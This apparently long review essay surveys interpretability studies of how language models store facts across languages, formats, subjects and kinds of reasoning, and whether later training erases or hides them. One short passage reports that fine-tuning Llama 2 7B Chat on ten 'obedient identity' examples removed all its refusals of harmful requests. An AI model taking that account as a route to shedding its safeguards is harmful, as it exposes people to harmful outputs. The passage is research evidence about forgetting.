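Small models can share facts between languages under the right conditions. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models with about two million weights on the birth and death details of invented people in two artificial languages. Names, cities and years were the same in both. Every model recalled facts almost perfectly in the language it had learned them in, but recall in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent. This cross-language recall was high only when the model had similar activations for the same fact in both languages, a pattern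 already visible early in training.

Separation was more likely when the language revealed more about the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. Adding new people so that each city appeared equally often in both languages improved recall across languages, and adding the same people in a way that increased the imbalance made it worse. Separation was also more likely when the model could easily recognise the language. Recall improved when the researchers split text into characters instead of whole words, and fell again when they put one language's sentences in capitals. This would help explain why languages with different scripts share less, since a single Greek letter is enough to identify Greek.

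### How much real languages share

The best-known evidence for sharing comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features (patterns of activations with a recognisable meaning) for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used causal tracing on questions about capital cities and found that the important activations were in similar network layers whatever the language. They also blended the internal states for one fact in two languages, such as English and Dutch, with little change in accuracy.

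All of this evidence is about activations, so it is weaker evidence about storage than it may seem. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) took language models each trained on a single language and fitted a rotation that converts one model's activations into another's. The rotation carried facts, such as a country's capital, from the English model to models of five other languages. These models share no weights, so similar activations can arise from entirely separate stores, presumably because their training texts describe the same world.

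Editing and ablation test storage more directly. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) replaced facts with false answers in one language and checked whether those answers appeared in others. When the multilingual model BLOOM answered a factual question correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36 percent of the time on average, but an edit carried over between such languages only 8.4 percent of the time. Edits spread much more easily between languages with the same script. Since an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, the low figure does not prove that there are separate copies.

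Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, used ablation instead. They trained models with a billion weights on English plus one other language. For each fact, they found the 100 MLP neurons that contributed most to the answer in each language, switched them off, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer:

transfer rate = (d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

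For a question in French, d_own is the fall after switching off the French neurons, and d_cross is the fall after switching off the English ones. The b terms are the corresponding falls when the neurons switched off belong to a different fact. A rate of 1 would mean the English neurons matter as much to the French answer as the French ones do.

With a vocabulary designed for 419 languages, the transfer rate was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With one designed only for English and the other language, it rose to 0.56 and 0.33. Facts are therefore partly shared between languages, and more so when the languages use the same script. In the control, switching off neurons chosen for a different fact cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 20, while switching off 100 random neurons made almost no difference. Most of the chosen neurons evidently help recall many facts,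 and the transfer rate covers only the effect beyond this general one.

The better vocabularies also made activations more similar across languages, but they did not increase the benefit of training on English for predicting text in the other language, which is another reason to treat similar activations and shared learning separately. Grammar may be easier to share across languages than facts. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that BLOOM had separate detectors for some grammatical patterns in different languages early in training, and that these later merged. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained an English model further on Persian text with every mention of the relevant subjects removed. On the strictest tests, the model could use very little of its English knowledge in Persian. Some apparent transfer of facts may therefore come from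 scattered mentions in the second language.

Whether sharing grows with scale depends partly on the measure. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models transfer more knowledge between languages, with diminishing returns, and *ATLAS* (2025) found that languages interfere with each other less in larger models. On *ECLeKTic* (2025), a test built on facts that Wikipedia covers unevenly across languages, Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred 65.0 percent of the facts it knew in the source language. This is far higher than the 5.9 percent in the table above, but the two figures measure different things. If a larger model gains twice as much from every exposure, in either language, it will answer more questions across languages, but the relative value of a foreign exposure will stay the same. A capable model may also translate the question internally and look up the answer in the original language, which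 would give good transfer from a single stored copy. Gaber and colleagues found some improvement with scale for English and Arabic, but none for the two copies of English.

### One fact in several formats

Models can also store knowledge separately for different formats within one language. Howe and Wingate trained models with 35 million weights on 15,000 invented people, whose details appeared in short biographies, in questions and answers, or in both. A model trained only on biographies could complete 83.8 percent of the facts in biographies. When they added questions and answers about the same people, that score fell to 18.8 percent, although the model answered nearly all the questions correctly. Giving the two formats separate vocabularies raised the biography score to 51.5 percent. The formats evidently interfered with each other, even though they contained the same facts.

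Howe and Wingate interpret this as competition for limited capacity. However, even at 100 bits per person, the facts would total only 1.5 million bits. The model could hold about 70 million bits at the 2 bits per parameter that Basareh and colleagues measured. The low learning rate, or the difficulty of learning to look facts up in two ways, might explain the result better than limited capacity.

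In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for the same division in models trained on ordinary data. They tested 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 230 facts in six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer, choosing the wrong answer, and judging a statement true or false.

If all the formats draw on a single store, a fact should become available in a new format as soon as two conditions hold. The model must know the fact in some other format, and it must be able to handle the new format in general. In symbols,

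E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

where E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably knows fact f in format t, and E(t) is the first at which it knows at least a quarter of all the facts in that format. For example, Olmo 3 7B reached that level on multiple-choice questions at about step 99,000. If it could already complete "The capital city of France is" by then, it should also have been able to pick Paris from a list.

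In the smaller model, the prediction failed for 47.9 percent of the 1,031 pairs of facts and formats that could test it. In the version with 32 billion weights, it failed for 50.3 percent. The smaller model's failure rate changed little with how strictly the researchers defined knowing a fact, but the larger model's fell to 33.5 percent under the strictest definition.

The failures could come from separate stores, but they could also come from a single store that holds facts with varying strength. A weakly stored fact might let the model choose Paris over Hanoi and Sofia but not produce the word unaided. The results partly fit this explanation. When the model already knew a fact in a format that only required it to choose or judge, the fact appeared on time in most other formats in just 3 to 42 percent of cases, compared with 40 to 90 percent when the model could already produce the answer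 itself. Varying strength explains this difference well, but it explains less clearly why a fact that the model can already produce in one format is so often missing from another.

### Masks for a fact and a format

To look for separate stores in the weights, Elhelo and colleagues trained masks on four OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models. A mask is a set of on-off switches, one for each MLP neuron and each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within attention). For each fact and format, an optimiser searched for a small set of parts that met three criteria:

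- **Necessary:** switching the parts off makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
- **Sufficient:** if a placeholder such as "xx" replaces the subject in the question, restoring only these parts' activations from the original question brings back the right answer.
- **Specific:** neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

The main example is OLMo 2 7B's knowledge of countries' official languages. Switching off the parts for one fact in one format cut accuracy on that combination by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Restoring the parts' activations recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. Gemma 2 27B gave similar results. The tests covered only facts that the models reliably got right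 in every format.

These results are hard to reconcile with one simple kind of shared store, in which each fact has a single location and each format has its own mechanism for reading it. In such a store, damaging a fact's location would affect that fact in every format, and damaging a format's mechanism would affect every fact in that format, but the masks had neither effect.

But the optimiser selected neurons to produce this result when switched off, and it could have found such a set even in a network where the two formats share neurons. Suppose that neuron 1 adds 2 to the score of the right answer in open questions and 1 in multiple choice, while neuron 2 adds 2 in open questions and subtracts 1 in multiple choice. Switching off both lowers the open-question score by 4 and leaves the multiple-choice score unchanged, although each neuron affects both formats. With about 350,000 neurons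 to choose from, there may be many such combinations.

Elhelo and colleagues reply that they tested the masks on wordings and facts that the optimiser had not used. This rules out masks that work only for particular prompts, but effects that cancel out could also do so for new wordings. The researchers also repeated the search without their original rule that masks for the same fact may not share parts. The sets of neurons still overlapped by only 5 percent on average, though this is well above the 0.4 percent expected for random sets from the same layers. The repeated search also kept the penalty for affecting other formats, which makes the optimiser less likely to select shared neurons.

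The masks show that a model can lose much of its ability to recall a fact in one format while keeping it in others. It is less certain that the model itself organises knowledge by format. One could switch off parts of each mask in different combinations, as in the strict test that Braun and colleagues used, to see whether the damage stays specific to one format. One could also run the same search on two arbitrary groups of wordings within a single format. If it found equally separate masks, formats would have no special status. Elhelo and colleagues do not settle how many sets of parts can support the same fact within one format.

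The masks have different effects when a model reasons step by step before it answers. In Gemma 2 9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off a format's own parts reduced accuracy by 20 to 72 percent for direct answers but by 12 to 30 percent with reasoning. Switching off the most damaging of the other formats' parts reduced accuracy by at most 8 percent for direct answers but by 11 to 31 percent with reasoning. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on the stores for several formats. This is plausible, since a model that writes out where a landmark is before choosing from a list has also produced the fact as a sentence. But the optimiser had penalised damage to other formats only for direct answers, so the extra damage under reasoning could also mean that the masks contain parts with a more general role, which the direct questions did not reveal.

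## Whether removing one domain leaves the others intact

The views lead to different predictions about what a model loses when someone removes part of it. On the shared-weights view, removing the neurons most active for biology should also damage law and physics. If facts have locations, a researcher who found enough of the biology facts could remove biology and little else. If knowledge divides by how text presents it, it should be possible to remove Chinese without damaging English, or program code without damaging prose, but not biology without damaging law when both are in English. The training-order view leads to no prediction about subjects, because pretraining mixes them all.

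Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether removing one domain leaves the others intact. One found no neurons specific to individual academic subjects, while the other found that different kinds of reasoning largely have their own neurons.

### Academic subjects, languages and code

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for specialised MLP neurons in three models with about 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They compared four groups of academic subjects (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and, separately, four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and program code). For each neuron, they measured the average size of its activation in each domain and computed

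domain share = average activation in one domain / sum of the averages in all four domains

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 0.25 in each. The researchers counted a neuron as strongly selective if its largest share was above 0.60, which means it has to be more than 4.5 times as active in one domain as it is on average in the other three. A neuron with average activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 doesn't qualify, because its largest share is 3/6, or 0.50.

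None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models met the criterion for an academic subject. In each model, 99 percent of neurons had a largest share of at most 0.388, so they were less than twice as active for the subject that activated them most as for the average of the others. Yet a probe could identify the subject from the models' activations with more than 85 percent accuracy. For languages and code, between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons met the criterion, depending on the model.

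For each domain, the researchers then switched off the 2 percent of neurons with the highest shares, measured the damage, and subtracted the damage caused by switching off the same number of random neurons. They spared the 0.1 percent of neurons that were most active overall, since removing those harms performance on every domain. Only about 1 percent of neurons had passed the threshold for any of the four kinds of text, so most of the neurons they switched off were not strongly selective.

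Removing the neurons for one kind of text did almost no harm to the models' predictions on other kinds. In the three models, it raised the loss on the targeted text by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37, while the average change on other text was never more than 0.06. A rise of 3.37 means the probability of the right next token typically fell by a factor of 29. The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the loss rose by 8.58 and the probability fell by a factor of more than 5,000. Removing those same neurons raised the loss on English by only 0.013.

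Removing the neurons for one academic subject lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points and on the others by 3 to 8 points. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as flat, which is a little too strong, since the damage to the target subject was up to 2.4 times the damage to the others. The shared-weights view allows a mild preference like this. Removing the elementary-science neurons hurt all four subjects, presumably because those questions depend on general vocabulary and common sense.

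The two comparisons used different measures, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions seldom falls far below chance, whereas the loss on a text has no upper limit. Still, the difference is too large for the measures alone to explain.

Armstrong and colleagues think that neurons specialise when parts of the training text use different tokens. Chinese and English share few tokens, while biology and physics texts share most of theirs. This explanation agrees with the experiments on copies of English with separate vocabularies, in which models learned facts separately for each copy.

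It is less clear whether the removed neurons held knowledge. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the network's last layers, where a model turns its internal state into a choice of token. Removing the Chinese neurons may have destroyed the model's ability to write Chinese without affecting what it had learned from Chinese texts. One could test this by asking the damaged model, in English, about facts that appeared only in its Chinese training texts.

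Code is separable from English, Spanish and Chinese text, but not from mathematics. Removing the code neurons lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of math problems in ordinary English, by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the score fell from 37.3 to 5.3 percent. Removing the English neurons lowered that model's score by 13.3 points but made little difference to the other two. Each test used only 150 questions, and removing random neurons happened to raise Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 30.7 to 36.0 percent, so differences of a few points mean little. The effect of removing the code neurons is much larger and appeared in all three models.

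### Kinds of reasoning in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in four groups, chosen to match four networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and program code.
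- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as judging whether an object will float.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

Each item in these tasks pairs two nearly identical prompts that have different right answers, such as "The keys on the table", which should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table", which should be followed by "is". To measure one neuron's importance directly, an experimenter could run the model on the first prompt, replace that neuron's activation with its value from the second, and see how far the answer shifts from "are" towards "is". These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons, so testing them all would take more than a million runs for each pair of prompts.

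Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each prompt and one calculation of gradients:

attribution = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient here is how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" rises per unit of the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its attribution is the difference in activation times the gradient, or 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A neuron whose activation differs just as much between the two words but has no influence on the verb gets zero, because its gradient is zero. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts also gets zero, however much the model depends on it. The attribution is only an estimate because it assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation.

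For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest attributions, which was 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same group and 3.0 percent for tasks in different groups. For sets of 1,311 neurons, that is about 300 shared neurons within a group and 76 across groups. Two random sets of that size would share about one, so even tasks in different groups share far more of their most important neurons than expected by chance.

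To test whether these neurons matter, the researchers took the set for one task and, while the model did another task, replaced each neuron's activation with its value from the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same group and by 2.5 points when they did not. The difference was smallest for social reasoning (7.9 against 2.0 points), where it was not statistically significant.

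These replacement values actively mislead the model, because they come from a prompt with a different answer. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with the activations set to zero, which is closer to removing the neurons:

| Source of the neurons | Misleading values: same group | Misleading values: other groups | Set to zero: same group | Set to zero: other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
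| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The numbers are losses of accuracy in percentage points. Setting the neurons to zero still reduced accuracy more within a group than outside it, but the losses were small. The model could still do most of the formal reasoning tasks without the neurons that had seemed most important for them. The experiment is good evidence that different kinds of reasoning depend on somewhat different neurons, but Han and colleagues did not completely remove one kind of reasoning while leaving the others intact.

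Tasks in the same group also share vocabulary and sometimes a prompt template, which alone might explain the overlap. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It did well on the language tasks but usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in the reasoning pairs. The overlap within groups was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. Similar prompts therefore do not automatically produce the grouping. But attribution patching can find little in a model that responds the same way to both prompts, so shared wording may still contribute to the overlap in models that can do the tasks.

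In a second check, the researchers tested the role of wording more directly. They sorted the tasks into four clusters by how many neurons they shared, then scored how well these clusters matched the original four groups, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no better than chance. Clusters based on shared neurons scored 0.78, while clusters based on the similarity of the prompts' meaning scored at most 0.39. Similar meaning therefore appears to explain only part of the pattern.

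### How both results can hold

The two studies divided the models' work differently, one by subject and the other by task. Biology and law questions in a multiple-choice exam both require the model to read a question, recall something and pick a letter. Adding numbers and judging whether a rubber duck floats require different computations. A model could therefore have no neurons specific to biology but still have neurons specific to arithmetic. The GSM8K result fits this, because code and mathematics problems differ in form but may need similar computations. Han and colleagues also found that mathematics and code tasks share many neurons.

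The studies also defined an important neuron differently. For example, a neuron whose activation averages 3 in every domain, but is 5 for one sum and 1 for another, would have a domain share of 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues would have passed over it, while attribution patching could rank it among the most important neurons for arithmetic. A neuron whose activation is 6 throughout any Chinese text and 1 elsewhere would have a domain share of 0.67, but its attribution would be zero on any pair of Chinese prompts, because its activation is the same for both.

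Much of the remaining disagreement may come from how many neurons the researchers switched off. Armstrong and colleagues switched off 2 percent at a time, 20 times the proportion in Han and colleagues' main test. When Han and colleagues varied the proportion in Qwen2.5-32B, the damage became less selective as they switched off more neurons. Switching off 0.05 percent lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a group and 1.2 points outside it. The losses were 29.0 and 6.2 points at 1 percent, and 43.0 and 16.6 points at 5 percent. At 2 percent, the ratio of the loss within a group to the loss outside it would presumably be between 4.7 and 2.6, not far above the highest ratio for academic subjects, 2.4. But the number of neurons cannot explain the results for languages, where switching off 2 percent was highly selective.

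The effect of model size is harder to assess. Hong and colleagues found more specialised neurons in larger models, and the smallest model in the 46-task study is more than three times the size of the largest that Armstrong and colleagues tested. But selectivity did not rise steadily with size among the six large models. The ratio of damage within groups to damage across them was 6.1 in the 24-billion-weight model, 12.3 in one of the 32-billion-weight models and 8.5 in the largest model.

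A joint test would have to vary subject and computation independently. For example, the questions could come from chemistry and economics, with some in each subject requiring a definition and others a calculation. Researchers could select neurons for each of the four combinations, remove the same number each time, and test the model on new questions of all four kinds. If neurons specialise by subject, removing those selected for chemistry calculations should hurt performance on chemistry definitions more than on economics calculations. If they specialise by computation, it should hurt performance on economics calculations more.

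To test whether removing one domain leaves the others intact, researchers would need to use the same answer format for every question, because the fact-and-format masks suggest that a difference in format alone can separate neurons. They would also need to apply both ways of choosing neurons to the same models, preferably several sizes from one family. They should silence the chosen neurons instead of inserting misleading values, and compare the damage with that from silencing random neurons of similar average activity.

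Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, come closest to such a test. They compared three law exams from different countries with tests of medicine, mathematics, physical common sense and translation, in seven models with roughly 4 to 20 billion weights. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient, which estimates the effect of setting that activation to zero. They then silenced the highest-scoring 0.5 percent of neurons for each task.

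The effect of silencing one task's neurons depended heavily on the model. In two Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, it tended to have little effect on the other tasks. In two Qwen3 models, performance on nearly every task fell close to zero. Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B fell in between. Silencing their mathematics neurons selectively damaged mathematics, but silencing the neurons for most other tasks caused general damage. Some neurons were among the most important for all seven tasks. GPT-OSS-20B had none of these shared neurons, but in Llama 3.1 8B they made up 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons selected for each task. When Onami and colleagues spared the shared neurons, silencing the rest of a task's neurons damaged only that task in every model.

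This suggests a common core of neurons alongside more specialised ones, which could explain why experiments differ in how much separation they find. The three law exams also shared relatively many neurons, and scores on them tended to fall together, which is some evidence for specialisation by subject.

But the scores suggest that the damage was often to the answer format rather than to knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score on the test of physical common sense fell from 78.8 percent to zero. The questions have two options, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge but still gave valid answers would score about 50 percent. Removing random neurons also raised its score on the Swiss law exam from 14.2 to 43.6 percent, and this is unlikely to have added legal knowledge. The unmodified model probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring did not recognise.

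Mixture-of-experts models appear to specialise by both content and format. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the most important neurons overlapped by 58 to 74 percent between samples from the same domain and by 15 to 24 percent between samples from different domains. It also found a division between multiple-choice and free-form tasks. The domains included Chinese, code and mathematics as well as medicine, so this is not a pure test of academic subjects.

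### Separating recall from reasoning

A model's stored facts may also be separable from its ability to reason with facts. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that they are. It compares Qwen2.5-7B's activations on recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", with those on reasoning questions, including puzzles that require working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language. Disabling the parts that were more active for recall lowered recall accuracy by 15 points and reasoning accuracy by 2. Disabling the parts that were more active for reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14 points and recall accuracy by 3.

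The test used only 30 questions of each type, so each of the larger effects amounts to about four or five questions. Some of the puzzles also differ from the recall questions in length, language and layout, and any of these differences could explain the different activations. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early network layers handle recall and late ones handle reasoning, but their cross-validated results fit this poorly. They list 15 layers as specialised for recall, ranging from layer 3 to layer 25, and only three as specialised for reasoning, two of which are layers 1 and 2.

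Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used a stricter method to separate knowledge of a language's form from the ability to do things with it. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five of their tasks tested form, such as verb agreement and plurals. The others tested function, such as comparing dates, keeping track of objects in boxes and naming capital cities.

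For each task, they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that is enough to do the task. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original prompt but replaced everything passing through other connections with its value from an altered prompt. They then computed

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score on the altered prompt) / (score of the full model − score on the altered prompt)

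If the full model scores 0.8, the altered prompt gives −0.7 and the circuit alone gives 0.05, the circuit recovers 0.75 of the 1.5-point gap, so its faithfulness is 50 percent. Each circuit had to reach 85 percent. This threshold guards against a common weakness of ablation experiments, in which damaging a few parts can ruin a task even though many other parts also contribute to it.

The circuits showed little sign of a separate region for language. The median overlap was 15 percent between two form tasks and 11 percent between a form task and a function task. Han and colleagues found a far sharper division, with 9.9 percent overlap among language tasks and 1.0 percent between language tasks and the rest. Requiring circuits to be 85 percent faithful may explain some of the difference, because a circuit for a whole task must include general-purpose parts that a list of the top 0.1 percent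 of neurons can leave out. Every circuit in every model included all the MLPs.

Hanna and colleagues did find a division between form and function tasks when they tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another. Median faithfulness was 11 percent between form tasks and 14 percent between function tasks, but only 1 or 5 percent between the two kinds, depending on which kind the circuit came from. When they grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five form tasks were in the same group. The two factual recall tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, formed a separate small group. But these tasks are almost the same, so this cannot show that recall in general has its own circuit.

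### Removing what few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated recall from some kinds of reasoning without first choosing neurons for either. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move from their trained values in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for directions that matter to many of them and low for directions that matter to only one fact or passage, even though changing such a direction may badly damage the model's performance on that fact or passage.

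Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each through a different direction that has a curvature of 100 for its own passage and zero for the others. Averaged over all the passages, each of these directions has a curvature of 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is also 1. Its average curvature is therefore ten times that of a memorised passage's direction, although it is a hundred times less important to each passage than that passage's own direction.

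To find such directions in OLMo 2 7B, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on about 20 million tokens. For each MLP weight matrix, they calculated the main directions v among its inputs and the main directions u among the gradients at its output. They could then write the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

The estimated curvature of each piece is λᵢ μⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strong input direction j is in typical text and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss depends on output direction i. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces, enough to account for 60 percent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in three of the model's 32 network layers.

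The edit affected some abilities far more than others:

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The contrast between the second and third rows is the best evidence here that stored facts are partly separable from the ability to use them. The edited model could still understand a question and find the answer in a text, but it was worse at answering from memory. The separation is far from complete, because the model kept at least 74 percent of its performance on questions from memory. The edit also raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.18, so the probability of the right next token typically fell by about a sixth.

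Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall, even though people usually think of arithmetic as reasoning. In one GSM8K problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the edited model's mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 percent. The model may have memorised many sums as if they were facts, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses for other text, and Merullo and colleagues do not claim to know which.

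This experiment therefore groups arithmetic with factual recall, whereas Han and colleagues found that arithmetic shares neurons with logic and code. These results are compatible because the same neurons can take part in both widely used and rarely used directions. Deleting a direction changes how the neurons work together without switching any of them off.

The edit also affected some kinds of factual knowledge much more than others. Accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the rarest type, the chief executives of companies, fell by 78 percent. This fits the shared-weights view, in which a fact repeated in many texts can become part of widely used structure.

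## Whether later training erases earlier knowledge or hides it

Ablation removes parts that a researcher has chosen, whereas later training changes weights throughout the model. Afterwards the model may fail on questions it used to answer, either because the knowledge is gone from the weights or because it is still there but the model no longer uses it. The training-order view is right only if old knowledge survives, since it describes earlier layers as remaining beneath later ones. The shared-weights view predicts lasting damage wherever old and new facts interfere.

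### How much models forget in post-training

A model's average score can stay the same while its knowledge changes. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after post-training may still have lost 100 right answers and gained 100 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question. They counted a question as forgotten if the model got it right before a stage of training and wrong afterwards.

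Some of these changes are just luck, since a model may guess correctly the first time and wrongly the second. The researchers subtracted an estimate of such cases:

expected chance losses = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Here a is the share of questions the model answers correctly and k is the number of options. With four options, a guessing model gets one question right for every three it gets wrong. In the example, 300 wrong answers before training imply about 100 lucky guesses. About 30 percent of those would turn into wrong answers by chance, so the corrected number of forgotten questions is 70 instead of 100.

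Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning and training on reasoning traces generally caused low to moderate forgetting, often alongside larger gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models usually forgot less. Forgetting was consistently high in models trained heavily on code reasoning alone. Losses also tended to be higher in the categories labelled "culture" and "knowledge", but this is poor evidence that facts are easier to forget than skills. The culture category consists of one task on sports and one on film recommendations, and the knowledge category includes counting objects.

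The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. But a model may answer a question correctly in, say, 80 percent of attempts. Because the researchers sampled answers with some randomness, such a question would count as forgotten 16 percent of the time even without any training between the two tests.

How much a model appears to forget also depends heavily on the prompt. When Harmon and colleagues gave chat-style prompts to models specialised in code, the models appeared to forget far more than when the prompts included worked examples. The models often buried their answers in program code. The researchers therefore note that their measure may reflect a failure to bring out knowledge that the model still has.

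Different kinds of post-training also cause different amounts of forgetting. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 80 billion weights and found that instruction tuning changed existing abilities most, while preference tuning changed them less and could partly restore lost ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, with similar or better performance on the new task. If preference tuning restores an ability, the earlier training probably did not erase it completely, although the model may have relearned some of it from the preference data.

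### Spurious forgetting

A cleaner test needs facts that the model could not relearn by accident. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps.

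To find out whether the original facts were still in the weights, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Instead, accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent when the retraining began within the first 150 steps of fine-tuning, and to 96 percent when it began at the end, so the model still had almost all of the facts it appeared to have forgotten.

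Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", their term for the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the training that had taught the model to answer questions, which suggests that the new training began by undoing the earlier training. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised final accuracy on the original people from 11 to 44 percent, and replaying 20 percent of the old data raised it to 77 percent.

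They observed something similar in Llama 2 7B Chat, which at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. Fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity reduced refusals to zero, and then fine-tuning on ten examples of refusal raised them to about 99 percent. This is weaker evidence than the biography experiment that the effect of earlier training survived, because refusing is a single general behaviour that the last ten examples might have taught from scratch.

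Task alignment also leaves it unclear why learning to answer questions about the new people should stop a model from answering questions about the original people, since both sets of questions had the same form.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which training only on new facts first hides old facts and then brings many of them back.

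They trained small transformers on biographies of 4,000 invented people, with attributes such as birthplace and employer. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. If Boston was in A's half, for example, nobody in group B was born in Boston. Each model trained on both groups together until it recalled every fact. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 500 new people.

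When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of groups A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, group B was barely affected at first, but recall of group A fell sharply, recovered, and then slowly declined. In a transformer with MLPs, it went from 53 percent at step 30 to 93 percent, and then to 75 percent. The model never saw group A again, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that had stayed in the weights.

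Recall fell further in a transformer without MLPs, to a low of 12 percent of the facts about group A. But for 86 percent of those facts, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. The model still usually matched each person in A with the right answer from that half, but it now ranked answers from B's half higher.

### The common shift

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a small memory like the linear memory described earlier, except that each key combines a part common to all facts with a part of its own:

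kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

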